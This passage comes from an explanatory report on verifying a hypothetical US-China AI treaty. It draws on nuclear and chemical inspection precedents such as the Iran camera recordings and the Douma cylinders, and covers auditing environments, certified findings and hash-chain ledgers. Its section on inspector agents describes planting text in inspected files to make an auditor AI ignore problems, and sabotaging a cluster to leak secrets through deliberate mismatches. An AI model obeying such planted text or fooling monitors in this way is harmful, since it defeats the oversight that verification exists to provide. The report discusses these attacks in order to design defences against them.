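In a complete record, whoever receives the disk in one row releases it in the next. Here the first driver took the disk and a second driver delivered it, but nobody signed for the handover between them. If the laboratory is two hours away, more than four hours are also unaccounted for.

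Because the hash still matches, the examiners can be confident that they have the same data that left the camera room, but not that nobody else has it. Someone able to open and reclose the seals could have copied the disk, and copying doesn't change the hash. This hardly matters for pictures of a cabinet. But if the disk had held the weights of A's best model, someone could have stolen them during those four hours, and no later test could establish whether they had.

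A more serious gap comes before the first row. The pictures went missing on 2 February, but the inspectors did not collect the disk until 4 February. A had sole custody of it for those two days, and a hash computed on the 4th cannot show what the disk held on the 2nd. As with the taps, the camera should send both states a hash of each picture as it takes it. The parties should also enter each handover in the ledger when it happens, because staff who write up the record afterwards can hide a gap.

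### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with these problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons dates from the early 1970s and explicitly provides for seals, cameras, inspections and sampling, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

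A seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it. The IAEA's traditional metal seal consists of two small caps that snap together over the ends of a wire threaded through the container's lid or door. Before issuing a seal, technicians record the unique pattern of marks inside the caps. An inspector later cuts off the seal, fits a new one and sends the old one to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the record. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre. Some electronic versions send light around the loop and log the time of any interruption, so an inspector also learns when somebody opened the container.

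Cameras show activity that a seal can't, such as workers moving equipment around a hall. Modern IAEA cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, and they digitally sign their pictures. They still need visits, and under the IAEA's standard practice, equipment that doesn't regularly transmit data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months. IranWire describes inspectors removing the memory from cameras in Iran while an Iranian representative watched.

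The IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Suppose inspectors weigh 50 drums of uranium and seal them. A year later they can check the seals instead of reweighing every drum, because an intact seal means the old weight still holds. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when an interruption lasts so long that they can no longer verify the movement, storage or condition of the material.

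If the seal on a drum breaks, the inspectors can weigh the drum again. But if they were monitoring an activity, such as making parts in a factory, there may be nothing left to measure.

### Dividing a sample

As another safeguard, chemical weapons inspectors avoid relying on a single laboratory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose annex on verification sets out the procedure. Staff of the inspected state normally take the sample at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch. The inspected state may keep a portion or take a duplicate. The analysis happens on site if possible. If the inspectors need to send the sample away, at least two laboratories must analyse it, and the OPCW chooses them from those it has certified.

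The OPCW seals the portions for transport and keeps an account of them, and the laboratories return whatever they don't use. The laboratories also receive control samples whose contents the OPCW already knows, so the OPCW is likely to detect a laboratory that contaminates its samples or invents results. Anyone trying to plant a false result would have to corrupt two laboratories in the same way, and testing the inspected state's own portion might still expose the fraud.

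Disks are easier to share than chemical samples because the joint laboratory can make any number of exact copies, check that each has the same hash, and give one to each state. But each copy makes a leak more likely, so copying suits pictures of a cabinet much better than a log of A's customers.

Chips are harder to check than a well-mixed liquid, whose samples all have the same composition, because two chips from the same batch may differ if somebody has sabotaged one. Specialists may also have to strip away a chip's layers one by one to see its circuits. This destroys the chip, so B can't inspect it thoroughly and then use it.

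B can instead dismantle a random selection. Suppose A supplies 40 taps and has sabotaged four of them. B picks ten to take apart, and the inspectors install the other 30. The chance that all four sabotaged taps are among the 30 is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

So B has a 70 percent chance of choosing at least one sabotaged tap. If A has sabotaged only one, the chance is 25 percent. If B does choose a sabotaged tap, it still has to recognise the sabotage, which may be impossible if the factory has only changed the chemistry of a chip. B must also seal or guard all the taps from delivery until installation. Otherwise A could deliver 40 good taps, wait for B to choose, and replace a few of the rest with sabotaged ones.

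The timing also matters to A. An unused tap contains none of A's secrets, so B can take it home. Once a tap has handled A's traffic, some of that traffic may remain in its memory, so A will want any examination to take place on A's own site or in the joint laboratory.

### Iran's camera recordings

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. The IAEA's September 2021 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, one of a long series with the same title, describes what happened next.

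On 21 February 2021, Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary understanding that the IAEA would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months. Its cameras and instruments would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and the IAEA could not look at them. Iran's atomic energy organisation said in a statement carried by Press TV (2021) that it would hand over the recordings if sanctions ended completely within the three months, and would otherwise erase them forever.

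This was a reasonable attempt to keep a future agreement possible, because the IAEA could watch the recordings and fill in the missing months if Iran returned to the deal. But the deadline gave Iran something to bargain with. In May the two sides agreed to keep the recordings for another month, until 24 June. Iran did not formally answer when the IAEA asked what would happen after that, and the IAEA had to rely on informal indications that its equipment was still running. The speaker of Iran's parliament said that Iran would never hand over any of the recordings, as World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires* reported.

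Meanwhile, on 23 June, an incident occurred at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israeli sabotage and removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one had been destroyed, another was badly damaged, and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three and put them under seal without examining them.

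In December the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the footage was missing, according to Business Recorder. Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* reports an unnamed Iranian official's reply that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too. Either could be right, but the IAEA had no independent way to find out because Iran had held the remains of the camera for more than two months before any inspector saw them.

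Iran alleged that the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras to plan the attack, but it gave no evidence, and the IAEA denied the claim (Gambrell, 2021, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*). To get cameras back into Karaj, the IAEA offered Iran a sample camera for its security officials to examine with inspectors present (IAEA, 2021). Inspectors under an AI treaty could likewise offer the inspected state a spare tap to examine.

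At a meeting in Tehran on 12 September 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed to a form of joint custody. Inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation. The IAEA's report of 26 September 2021 records that the servicing went ahead everywhere except the Karaj workshop, where Iran turned the inspectors away. Iran allowed new cameras there in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

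On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that the extra equipment had to be removed. In three days inspectors removed all 27 cameras and two other instruments. About 40 cameras under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The recordings remained in Iran under IAEA seals. In its report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the cameras were reinstalled within three to four weeks.

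They did not return. In September 2022, the IAEA reported that, if monitoring resumed, it would first have to determine whether the recordings were complete and accurate. Even if they were, it expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. The IAEA's 2025 report in the series acknowledged that, by September 2025, it was no longer possible to restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges.

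The recordings may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors left cameras and data in storage at the Tehran Research Centre and at two workshops in Isfahan. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The IAEA's account of the damage does not mention the recordings. In June 2026 the IAEA still could not give any figure for Iran's centrifuges, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

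To defeat this arrangement, Iran only had to refuse access until the recordings lost their value; it did not need to break any seals. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna has argued that recording the data was a political decision and not one of Iran's safeguards obligations. That argument points to a weakness in the original understanding, under which the IAEA accepted evidence that it had no firm right to see.

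The seals worked well where inspectors could reach them. In April 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it had moved the production machines from Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors checked the same day and found every machine still under seal, so they knew that none was operating (IAEA 2022). At Isfahan they couldn't tell whether production had begun, because the evidence consisted of recordings they couldn't watch.

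### The Douma cylinders

On 7 April 2018, a chemical attack on the Syrian city of Douma killed more than 40 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chlorine Cylinders Destroyed by Air Strike in Syria*. Two chlorine cylinders found there were central to the investigation. The OPCW inspected them at a site in Syria in November 2020 and wanted to take them to The Hague. Syria refused, as France's ambassador to the OPCW recalled in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Luis Vassy* (2021).

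The OPCW had told Syria not to open, move or alter the two cylinders without its written consent. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), Syria reported on 9 July 2021 that an attack on a military site on 8 June had destroyed both cylinders. The site was about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them, and Syria had not told the OPCW about the move before then.

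On 15 July the OPCW asked for information about the move and for any remains. Syria did not answer that request or two further letters in August and September, according to Al-Bab's *Syria falls silent over claim that Israel destroyed evidence*. At the UN Security Council, Britain's ambassador called the affair unauthorised interference with evidence. Syria's ambassador blamed Israel for the attack and complained that the OPCW had failed to condemn it (Ynetnews quotes both).

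The custody record has no entries between the last inspection, in November 2020, and the reported destruction in June 2021. Nobody outside Syria could say who moved the cylinders, when, or why they ended up at a military site. An air strike may have destroyed them, but because Syria had moved them in secret, the OPCW had no reason to believe Syria's account.

The investigation continued after the loss, and in January 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. They still had samples, measurements and photographs from earlier visits. Inspectors who have to leave an object behind should therefore gather as much information from it as they can while they have access, and keep that information somewhere else.

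Iran and Syria were both able to blame missing evidence on an attack by a third party. An AI data centre could also suffer a fire, flood or air strike, so a treaty should specify beforehand what happens if evidence disappears while the Prover has it. If losing evidence has no consequences for the Prover, it has little reason to protect it. But if every loss counts as a violation, an enemy could put the Prover in violation by bombing the building where the evidence is stored. A reasonable rule would treat the loss as a failed check and require more inspections instead of declaring the Prover guilty.

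### Choosing a custodian

There are four obvious ways to arrange custody of a physical object.

| Custodian | Risk to integrity | Risk to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The Prover | It can destroy the object, withhold it or claim an accident | Lowest, because nothing leaves its control |
| The Verifier | It can alter the object or plant evidence | Highest, because it can copy any data |
| Both, with a seal each | Opening it alone should leave a trace, but the state that controls the building can deny access | Low while both seals hold |
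| A neutral body | Its staff may make mistakes or give in to pressure | Its staff may leak, and either state may hack it |

The Verifier could reasonably keep custody of equipment that has never handled secrets, such as the ten taps that B takes apart. A would rightly refuse to let it keep almost anything else. If B found evidence of cheating on a disk that had spent a month in B's own laboratory, few other governments would be convinced.

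Two seals are a better basis for trust, provided that neither state can copy the other's. But a broken seal doesn't show who broke it. B could break its own seal and blame A, so both states also need to watch the room, with cameras or guards. Where the items are kept matters even more. The recordings in Iran had two seals for a time, but they were in Iranian buildings. If they had been in a third country, Iran could still have refused to let anyone open them, but it could not have credibly threatened to erase them, and the 2025 attacks would not have put them at risk.

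The case for a neutral body is partly historical. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. These institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A US-China agreement would probably start with each side inspecting the other, but they could still hire a neutral custodian for the evidence.

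Even neutral inspectors come under suspicion. In November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward might prompt IAEA staff to spy for Washington, and Grossi wrote to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*).

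This temptation would be stronger in the AI industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A technician at the neutral body who handles one company's disks could be working for that company's rival a few months later. The body would therefore need strict rules on where its staff can work after they leave, and it should hold as little readable data as possible.

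No single custodian suits every item. A reasonable division would leave customer traffic with A, since B already has the hashes, and store camera disks, old seals and suspect devices in a third country under two seals. B could choose any of the unused hardware to keep. A could reduce the secrecy risk further by sending an encrypted copy abroad, with several parties sharing the key.

### From uranium drums to AI chips

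Much of this practice would work for AI with little change. Numbered seals can protect server racks and cabinets, and custody records can track chips and disks. The IAEA already requires states to list all the nuclear material at a facility. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes an equivalent inventory for data centres, covering chips, memory, storage units and networking equipment. Such an inventory would supply the identifiers for the custody records. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it depends on a central body with the power to demand the information.

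Cameras that send out hashes of their pictures could improve on the Iranian arrangement, in which the IAEA could not confirm from late May 2021 that some of its instruments were still working. With such a camera in A's data centre, B would know within seconds if the camera stopped working, but A could still refuse to hand over the pictures.

A gap in monitoring becomes serious much sooner with AI. The IAEA thought it might recover from an interruption of three to four weeks. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 9,000 chips can complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 77 hours, so three weeks without monitoring would allow six such runs. Inspectors could then count the chips and find all 9,000 in place, but they could not tell from the chips what had been computed.

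A server also needs more attention than a drum of uranium, which can sit untouched for years. Chips fail, and technicians have to open the rack to replace them. If 5 percent of the 9,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace 450, or more than one a day. Each time, somebody has to cut a seal, log both chips and fit a new seal. An inspector who does this every day may stop looking closely.

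A sealed rack is still cabled to a network, so somebody on another continent can change a server's software without touching the seal. An intact seal therefore shows only that the hardware is the same. To know what the server is running, B would also need the taps, the replays and a trustworthy hash of its software.

The biggest difference is that data can be copied. If inspectors find a tonne of uranium in one warehouse, the same tonne can't be hidden in another, but a model they find on one disk may have a hundred more copies elsewhere. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires destruction certificates for discarded chips, which makes sense because chips can't be copied the way data can. A certificate for a forbidden model would prove much less, because even if inspectors shredded every disk on their list and checked off each serial number, A could have copied the model the night before.

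## Turning an inspection result into a certified finding

By early April, A and B hold identical lists of first-quarter hashes, and B has drawn its 3,000 records. But a government can't sign a list of hashes as a statement about its rival's behaviour. Somebody first has to examine A's secret traffic, reduce the result to something A will allow out of the building, and take responsibility for it by signing a certified finding.

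### The auditing environment

Cankaya proposes carrying out the examination inside A's data centre, in an auditing environment that might fill only three server racks. The environment would contain three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Their hardware and software would come from separate suppliers, because a flaw common to all three would let one attacker corrupt them all. The clusters' only outside connections would be a few fibres that both states monitor.

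The check has six steps:

1. B sends in the hashes of the records it has drawn, over a link that carries light in one direction only.
2. A supplies the original traffic and the matching manifest entries, and optical splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster reassembles the traffic into messages and files, and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
4. Each cluster reruns the computation.
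5. Each cluster checks the job against the treaty's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare verdicts, and if they agree, A and B both receive the result.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for B to trust fully. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a small, simple processor. The processor gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that A recorded, so sabotaged chips can't copy it to fake a match. The processor itself then compares the chips' output with the recorded one.

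By default, the environment releases very little. If every record passes, it may release only the hashes B challenged. If some fail, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious ones. Even a blocked result can leak information. B's cluster works on A's readable data, so it could be sabotaged to produce a false mismatch whenever a particular bit of A's secrets was a 1. Each deliberate fault would leak one bit to B. Cankaya wants the two states to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

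If the environment released a separate pass or fail for each record, one quarter's audit could leak up to 3,000 bits of A's secrets, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. A single total between 0 and 3,000 carries fewer than 12 bits. The finding should therefore give the total and identify individual records only if they fail.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests instead putting the computers in a neutral data centre that both states oversee. A would then have to send its traffic off site, which Cankaya's rules forbid. Harack also points out that B may have secrets, such as a test of whether a model understands biological weapons. The test may contain dangerous knowledge, and if A knows it beforehand, A can train the model to pass. This would be a problem in Cankaya's design, because A can watch everything that B sends in. The quarterly replay doesn't have this problem, because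 its method can be public as long as the choice of records is unpredictable.

Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which A could show that a computation was correct without any of B's computers handling the data. He cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip could produce 3,000 proofs in 28 days, which is practical. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips in them.

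### Yes-or-no answers about warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Radiation from a warhead can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement may also reveal its design. An information barrier takes the measurement but hides it from the inspectors, showing them only the type of answer the parties agreed to reveal.

Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together and built two prototypes, one in each country. Hoibraten (2011) describes a radiation detector attached to a control unit that shows a green light if fissile material is present and a red light if it isn't. An American system, TRIS, compares an object's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents the latest version, in which one half of the device handles all the sensitive data and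 the other half lets only non-sensitive messages through.

The inspector has to know that the host hasn't wired the inspection device to show a green light whatever it finds, and the host has to know that the device isn't recording its secrets. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* therefore requires both sides to approve the equipment as unable to acquire sensitive information and restricted to agreed tasks.

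Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, tried to make the box simple enough to check. Their circuit has no software and consists of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Raw signals from the detector pass through only 15 of these parts. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. In a test, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real weapon component, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part in the factory or in transit, and that their work does not cover the detector or the cables.

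A device with 500 parts can't rerun a large AI model, so Cankaya keeps the narrow output of an information barrier but replaces the simple box with computers that check one another. A should also have the right to examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match its approved description, as an inspected state does under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

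AI checks will change more often than nuclear ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection protocols to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A finding must therefore identify the exact version of the software that produced it. Otherwise nobody could repeat the check or tell whether a newly discovered bug had affected the result.

### Inspector agents

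Exact replay can show which model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer was part of a fraud. Judging that requires reading the conversation, and human inspectors would remember what they read. Harack notes that the parties can inspect a program byte by byte to see what it retains, which they can't do with a person.

Inspector agents are AI systems that read the evidence and return a verdict. Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, whose agent used measurements such as power consumption and temperature to classify a job as training or inference. The agent also reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on.

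*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the most detailed protocol. B's software sends questions to an auditor agent that can search A's files, and a filter blocks every answer except true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80. One session is too short to reveal a whole 256-bit key, but four could in principle. A treaty would need to limit the total number of bits revealed over many years.

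Rowstron tested the protocol on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When he supplied the wrong paper for each set of code, the system detected every mismatch. Its answers were less consistent on matters of opinion. Three of the questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed between the two runs. Rowstron found that most of these seemed borderline. His tests sent the material to a Google model running elsewhere, but a treaty version would have to run the model inside the auditing environment.

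A might also try to manipulate the agent by planting text in A's files that tells it to ignore problems. Rowstron sees no practical way to block this, since the agent has to read the files. Instead, the system hashes everything the agent reads into a chain that A must sign, so a successful trick leaves evidence. However, the system encrypts the full log with A's key, so B can't search it without A's cooperation. In a data centre, A's customers write much of the traffic, so one of them could plant such text without A knowing.

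Agents also make it hard to apply the rule that the three clusters must agree. Three different agents would often disagree about borderline cases. If all the clusters ran the same agent in an exactly repeatable way, they would agree, but they would also make the same mistakes. It might be better if A, B and the third party each chose an agent and every cluster ran all three. The clusters could then confirm each agent's verdict, and the finding would report any disagreement among the agents.

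Even a fairly accurate agent would raise many false alarms. Suppose that three of the 3,000 records come from a forbidden job, and the agent catches all three but also flags 1 percent of the innocent records. About 30 of the 33 records it flags are then innocent. The agents' verdicts should therefore go in a separate entry, as grounds for further investigation, and should not alter the result of the replay. According to Cankaya, Anthropic takes similar care with Clio, its tool for analysing how people use its models, and deliberately keeps Clio's results out of automated enforcement.

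### A sample entry

Chemical weapons inspectors already write reports much like a certified finding. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) puts what the state declared next to what the inspectors verified. It has sections for uncertainties, incidents and how well the state cooperated, and annexes for samples, equipment and interviews.

The entry below adapts this approach to the invented case. All the details are illustrative.

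| Field | Entry 2,417 |
|---|---|
| Site and period | A's monitored data centre, 1 January to 31 March |
| Rule tested | Monitored chips may run only approved models |
| Method | Hash check and exact replay, procedure 4 |
| Software | Version 2.1, with a hash of the code on each cluster |
| Commitments sampled | Root hash covering 400 million captured records; hashes of A's manifests; the random number that fixed the draw |
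| Number checked | 3,000 drawn, 3,000 checked |
| Result | 3,000 reproduced, 0 mismatches, 0 missing |
| Confidence bound | Under 0.1% of captured records false, at 95% confidence, if the check detects every false record it examines |
| Not tested | Purpose of the jobs, traffic that bypassed the taps, undeclared chips |
| Faults | One replay repeated after a power failure |
| Custody references | Entries 2,180 to 2,184: camera disk, 40 minutes missing on 2 February, one handover unsigned |
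| Signatures | Neutral team leader; B's inspector |
| Receipt | A's representative, 22 April, with a comment that the camera had failed |
| Dissent | One inspector would count only records from before 2 February |
| Release class | Restricted |
| Corrects | Entry 2,409, which gave the wrong software version |

The entry gives both the number of records drawn and the number checked because losing records can bias the sample. If A could get 50 unfavorable records excluded as faulty, the remaining 2,950 would no longer be a random selection.

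Because nobody may edit an old entry, the last field points to the mistaken one, and both remain readable.

The dissent concerns the camera on the cabinet containing the taps. If somebody replaced a tap during the camera's 40-minute gap, the replacement could have omitted traffic from then on. Only about 1,070 of the 3,000 sampled records would date from before the gap, which came 32 days into the 90-day quarter. Those records would support a bound of only about 0.28 percent, and the finding would cover nothing after 1 February. The other inspectors might reply that the taps' seals were intact. Readers need to see both views because the custody record affects how much they can rely on the finding.

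### What 3,000 clean checks support

The confidence bound comes from working backwards through the sampling formula. Setting the chance of 3,000 clean checks to 5 percent gives the highest rate of false records, p, that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998,

or just under 0.1 percent.

A clean result can still occur by luck. If 100 data centres each had a false-record rate of 0.1 percent, about five would pass in any quarter. If the check detects only half of the false records it examines, the bound doubles to 0.2 percent.

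One unexplained mismatch would raise the bound from 0.10 to about 0.16 percent. This is a small statistical change, but B might regard a single forged record as proof of bad faith.

A government has to make several further assumptions to conclude from "under 0.1 percent false" that A is compliant. Up to 400,000 of the 400 million records could still be false. A could have used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, or run a banned job on undeclared chips. It could also have broken another rule, such as the one requiring notice before it moves chips.

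Somebody also has to make the political choice of whether 0.1 percent is low enough. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a scientist. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

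A government can also reach a judgement without an inspection result. In January 2023 the United States determined that Russia was not complying with New START, a treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, because Russia had refused inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Under an AI treaty, the inspectors could certify that A had refused them entry on a particular day, and B would decide what to conclude from the refusal.

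Certified findings should avoid the words "compliant" and "violation". If inspectors had to judge guilt, states would put more pressure on them, and a legal dispute could delay a statement of fact that nobody contested.

### Who should certify

The inspectors could come from the rival state, an international inspectorate or outside laboratories. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined how states have handled this choice. They used the same Uppsala University data as Andersson Sundén and colleagues, covering 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, but counted 31 agreements instead of 33.

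In bilateral agreements, the parties nearly always inspected each other. For example, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén et al.). In multilateral agreements, institutions handled almost half of the mechanisms. A body created by the treaty handled 26 percent, and an existing outside body handled 21 percent.

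The pattern differs for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion or an accusation. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of 13 challenge verifications, although they handled only 21 percent of all the mechanisms. The sample is small, and the data cover what states agreed to, which may differ from what worked best. But states have an obvious reason to prefer institutions here, since few third countries would believe an accuser's account of what its own inspectors found. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from challenge inspection teams.

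Private auditors have the technical skills, but their independence is doubtful. In September 2026, several leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to use independent external auditors. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord neither names the auditors nor sets detailed standards for their tests. An American firm working for an American AI company would have little credibility in Beijing, as would a Chinese firm working for a Chinese AI company in Washington.

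For the quarterly replay, it seems best for a neutral team leader and an inspector from B to both sign the finding. B's government is more likely to believe its own inspector, and other governments are more likely to believe the neutral one. The neutral leader could work for a jointly governed technical secretariat of the kind that War on the Rocks suggests for a US-China agreement. After an accusation, neutral inspectors should certify the finding alone. An outside laboratory could analyse a suspect chip or test software, and the inspectors could attach its report to their finding.

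### Signatures, dissent and readers

The inspected state should have to acknowledge receipt of a finding, but should not have to sign the finding itself. Requiring its signature would let it block any finding it disliked. Without a signed receipt, though, it could later claim that it had never seen the finding or had no chance to reply. The OPCW takes a similar approach. Only the inspection team's leader signs the final report, and an annex holds the inspected state's comments.

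In Rowstron's protocol, A signs to confirm that it showed the evidence and that the auditor reached this verdict, but A doesn't have to agree with the verdict. The protocol issues no certificate until A signs, so A could block certification by refusing. A treaty should split the signature in two. A would sign for the evidence when it supplied the traffic, before anyone knew the result, and sign again afterwards to acknowledge the finding. If A did not respond within, say, 72 hours, the inspectors would record that and file the finding anyway.

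An inspector who disagrees with a finding should record the dissent in the same entry, with reasons and a signature. The OPCW's form likewise has an annex for inspectors' differing observations. A dissent should not block the finding, because then a single inspector, perhaps under pressure from their home government, could stop any result. The team leader should not be able to shorten the dissent or give it a more restrictive release class. If the clusters in the auditing environment produce conflicting outputs, there is no result to certify, and the entry should record only that the check was inconclusive.

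The OPCW marks its reports with one of four levels, from unclassified to highly protected. An AI treaty could use a similar scale:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| A | The whole entry, the sampled traffic and the private manifest |
| B and the certifying inspectors | The whole entry, with hashes of any failed records but not their contents |
| Neutral custodians | The rule, method, result, bound, dissent and signatures |
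| Other governments and the public | The rule, result, bound and any dissent, with technical details removed |

Every copy of the ledger has to be identical, so inspectors can't write a different entry for each reader. They can instead replace each restricted field with a commitment and give the contents only to readers entitled to them. The public should see that a dissent exists even if its details are secret, because a finding that appears unanimous may carry more weight than it deserves.

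Fields that seem harmless also need care. The total of 400 million records reveals how busy A's data centre was. B can already get that total by counting the hashes, but A's commercial competitors can't. A War on the Rocks article warns that a government could combine a series of such figures with satellite images, power use and hiring to work out a laboratory's development schedule, and that future AI systems may infer more from stored data than today's can. It argues that the inspected party should be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. The splitters on the outgoing fibre let A verify what left the auditing environment, but A has no comparable way to check what B's analysts later infer from five years of findings.

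## Building a ledger that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

The signatures on entry 2,417 protect its wording, but they don't stop somebody from removing the whole entry years later or inserting a false one before it. The ledger therefore has to link its entries so that a change to one visibly changes the rest.

### A chain of hashes

Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) addresses the similar problem of preventing people from giving a digital document a false date, even if the service that issues the dates helps them. The solution also had to work without the service seeing the document. One of the paper's solutions is a hash chain, which links each new record to the ones before it.

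Suppose the treaty ledger has only four entries, with hashes e₁ to e₄. Each link h combines the previous link with the hash of the new entry:

h₁ = e₁

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

Now suppose A secretly opens the tap cabinet and reseals it with seal 5082. One of A's hackers then changes the seal number in entry 2 to match. The table uses short invented values instead of real hashes.

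| Entry | Link before the edit | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A declares 9,000 chips | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| 2. Inspectors put seal 5081 on the tap cabinet | 7e02 | d5b8 |
| 3. Inspectors collect the camera disk | 3fa9 | 06e1 |
| 4. The laboratory confirms that 40 minutes are missing | b81d | 4c77 |

If the hacker changes only the entry, it no longer matches the stored link 7e02, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the fault at entry 2. If the hacker also replaces links 2 to 4, the chain will be consistent again. But if B wrote down b81d before the edit, it will notice that the ledger now ends in 4c77. B needs only one saved link to detect a change to any entry that came before it.

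It makes sense to put some of these saved links where nobody can alter them. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that a company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. To rewrite its records unnoticed, Surety would have to replace that issue in every library that keeps a copy. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) recommends a similar precaution for logs of AI decisions, because a log's operator might otherwise rebuild the entire history with altered contents. A treaty body could print its latest hash in one newspaper in each capital.

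Printing the ledger's hash in a newspaper also helps date its entries, because every entry the hash covers must have existed by the morning it was printed. If an inspector copies yesterday's printed hash into a new report, that shows the report is no older than yesterday. The copied hash and the later printed hash that covers the report together date it to within a day or so, and neither state has to trust the other's clock.

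### From a chain to a tree

A chain is slow to check. To confirm one early entry in a ledger of 10 million, another government needs the hash of every later entry so it can recompute the chain through the last link. At 32 bytes each, those hashes could total 320 megabytes.

A Merkle tree is much faster to check because it combines the hashes in pairs. For the same four entries,

P = H(e₁ ‖ e₂)

Q = H(e₃ ‖ e₄)

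R = H(P ‖ Q).

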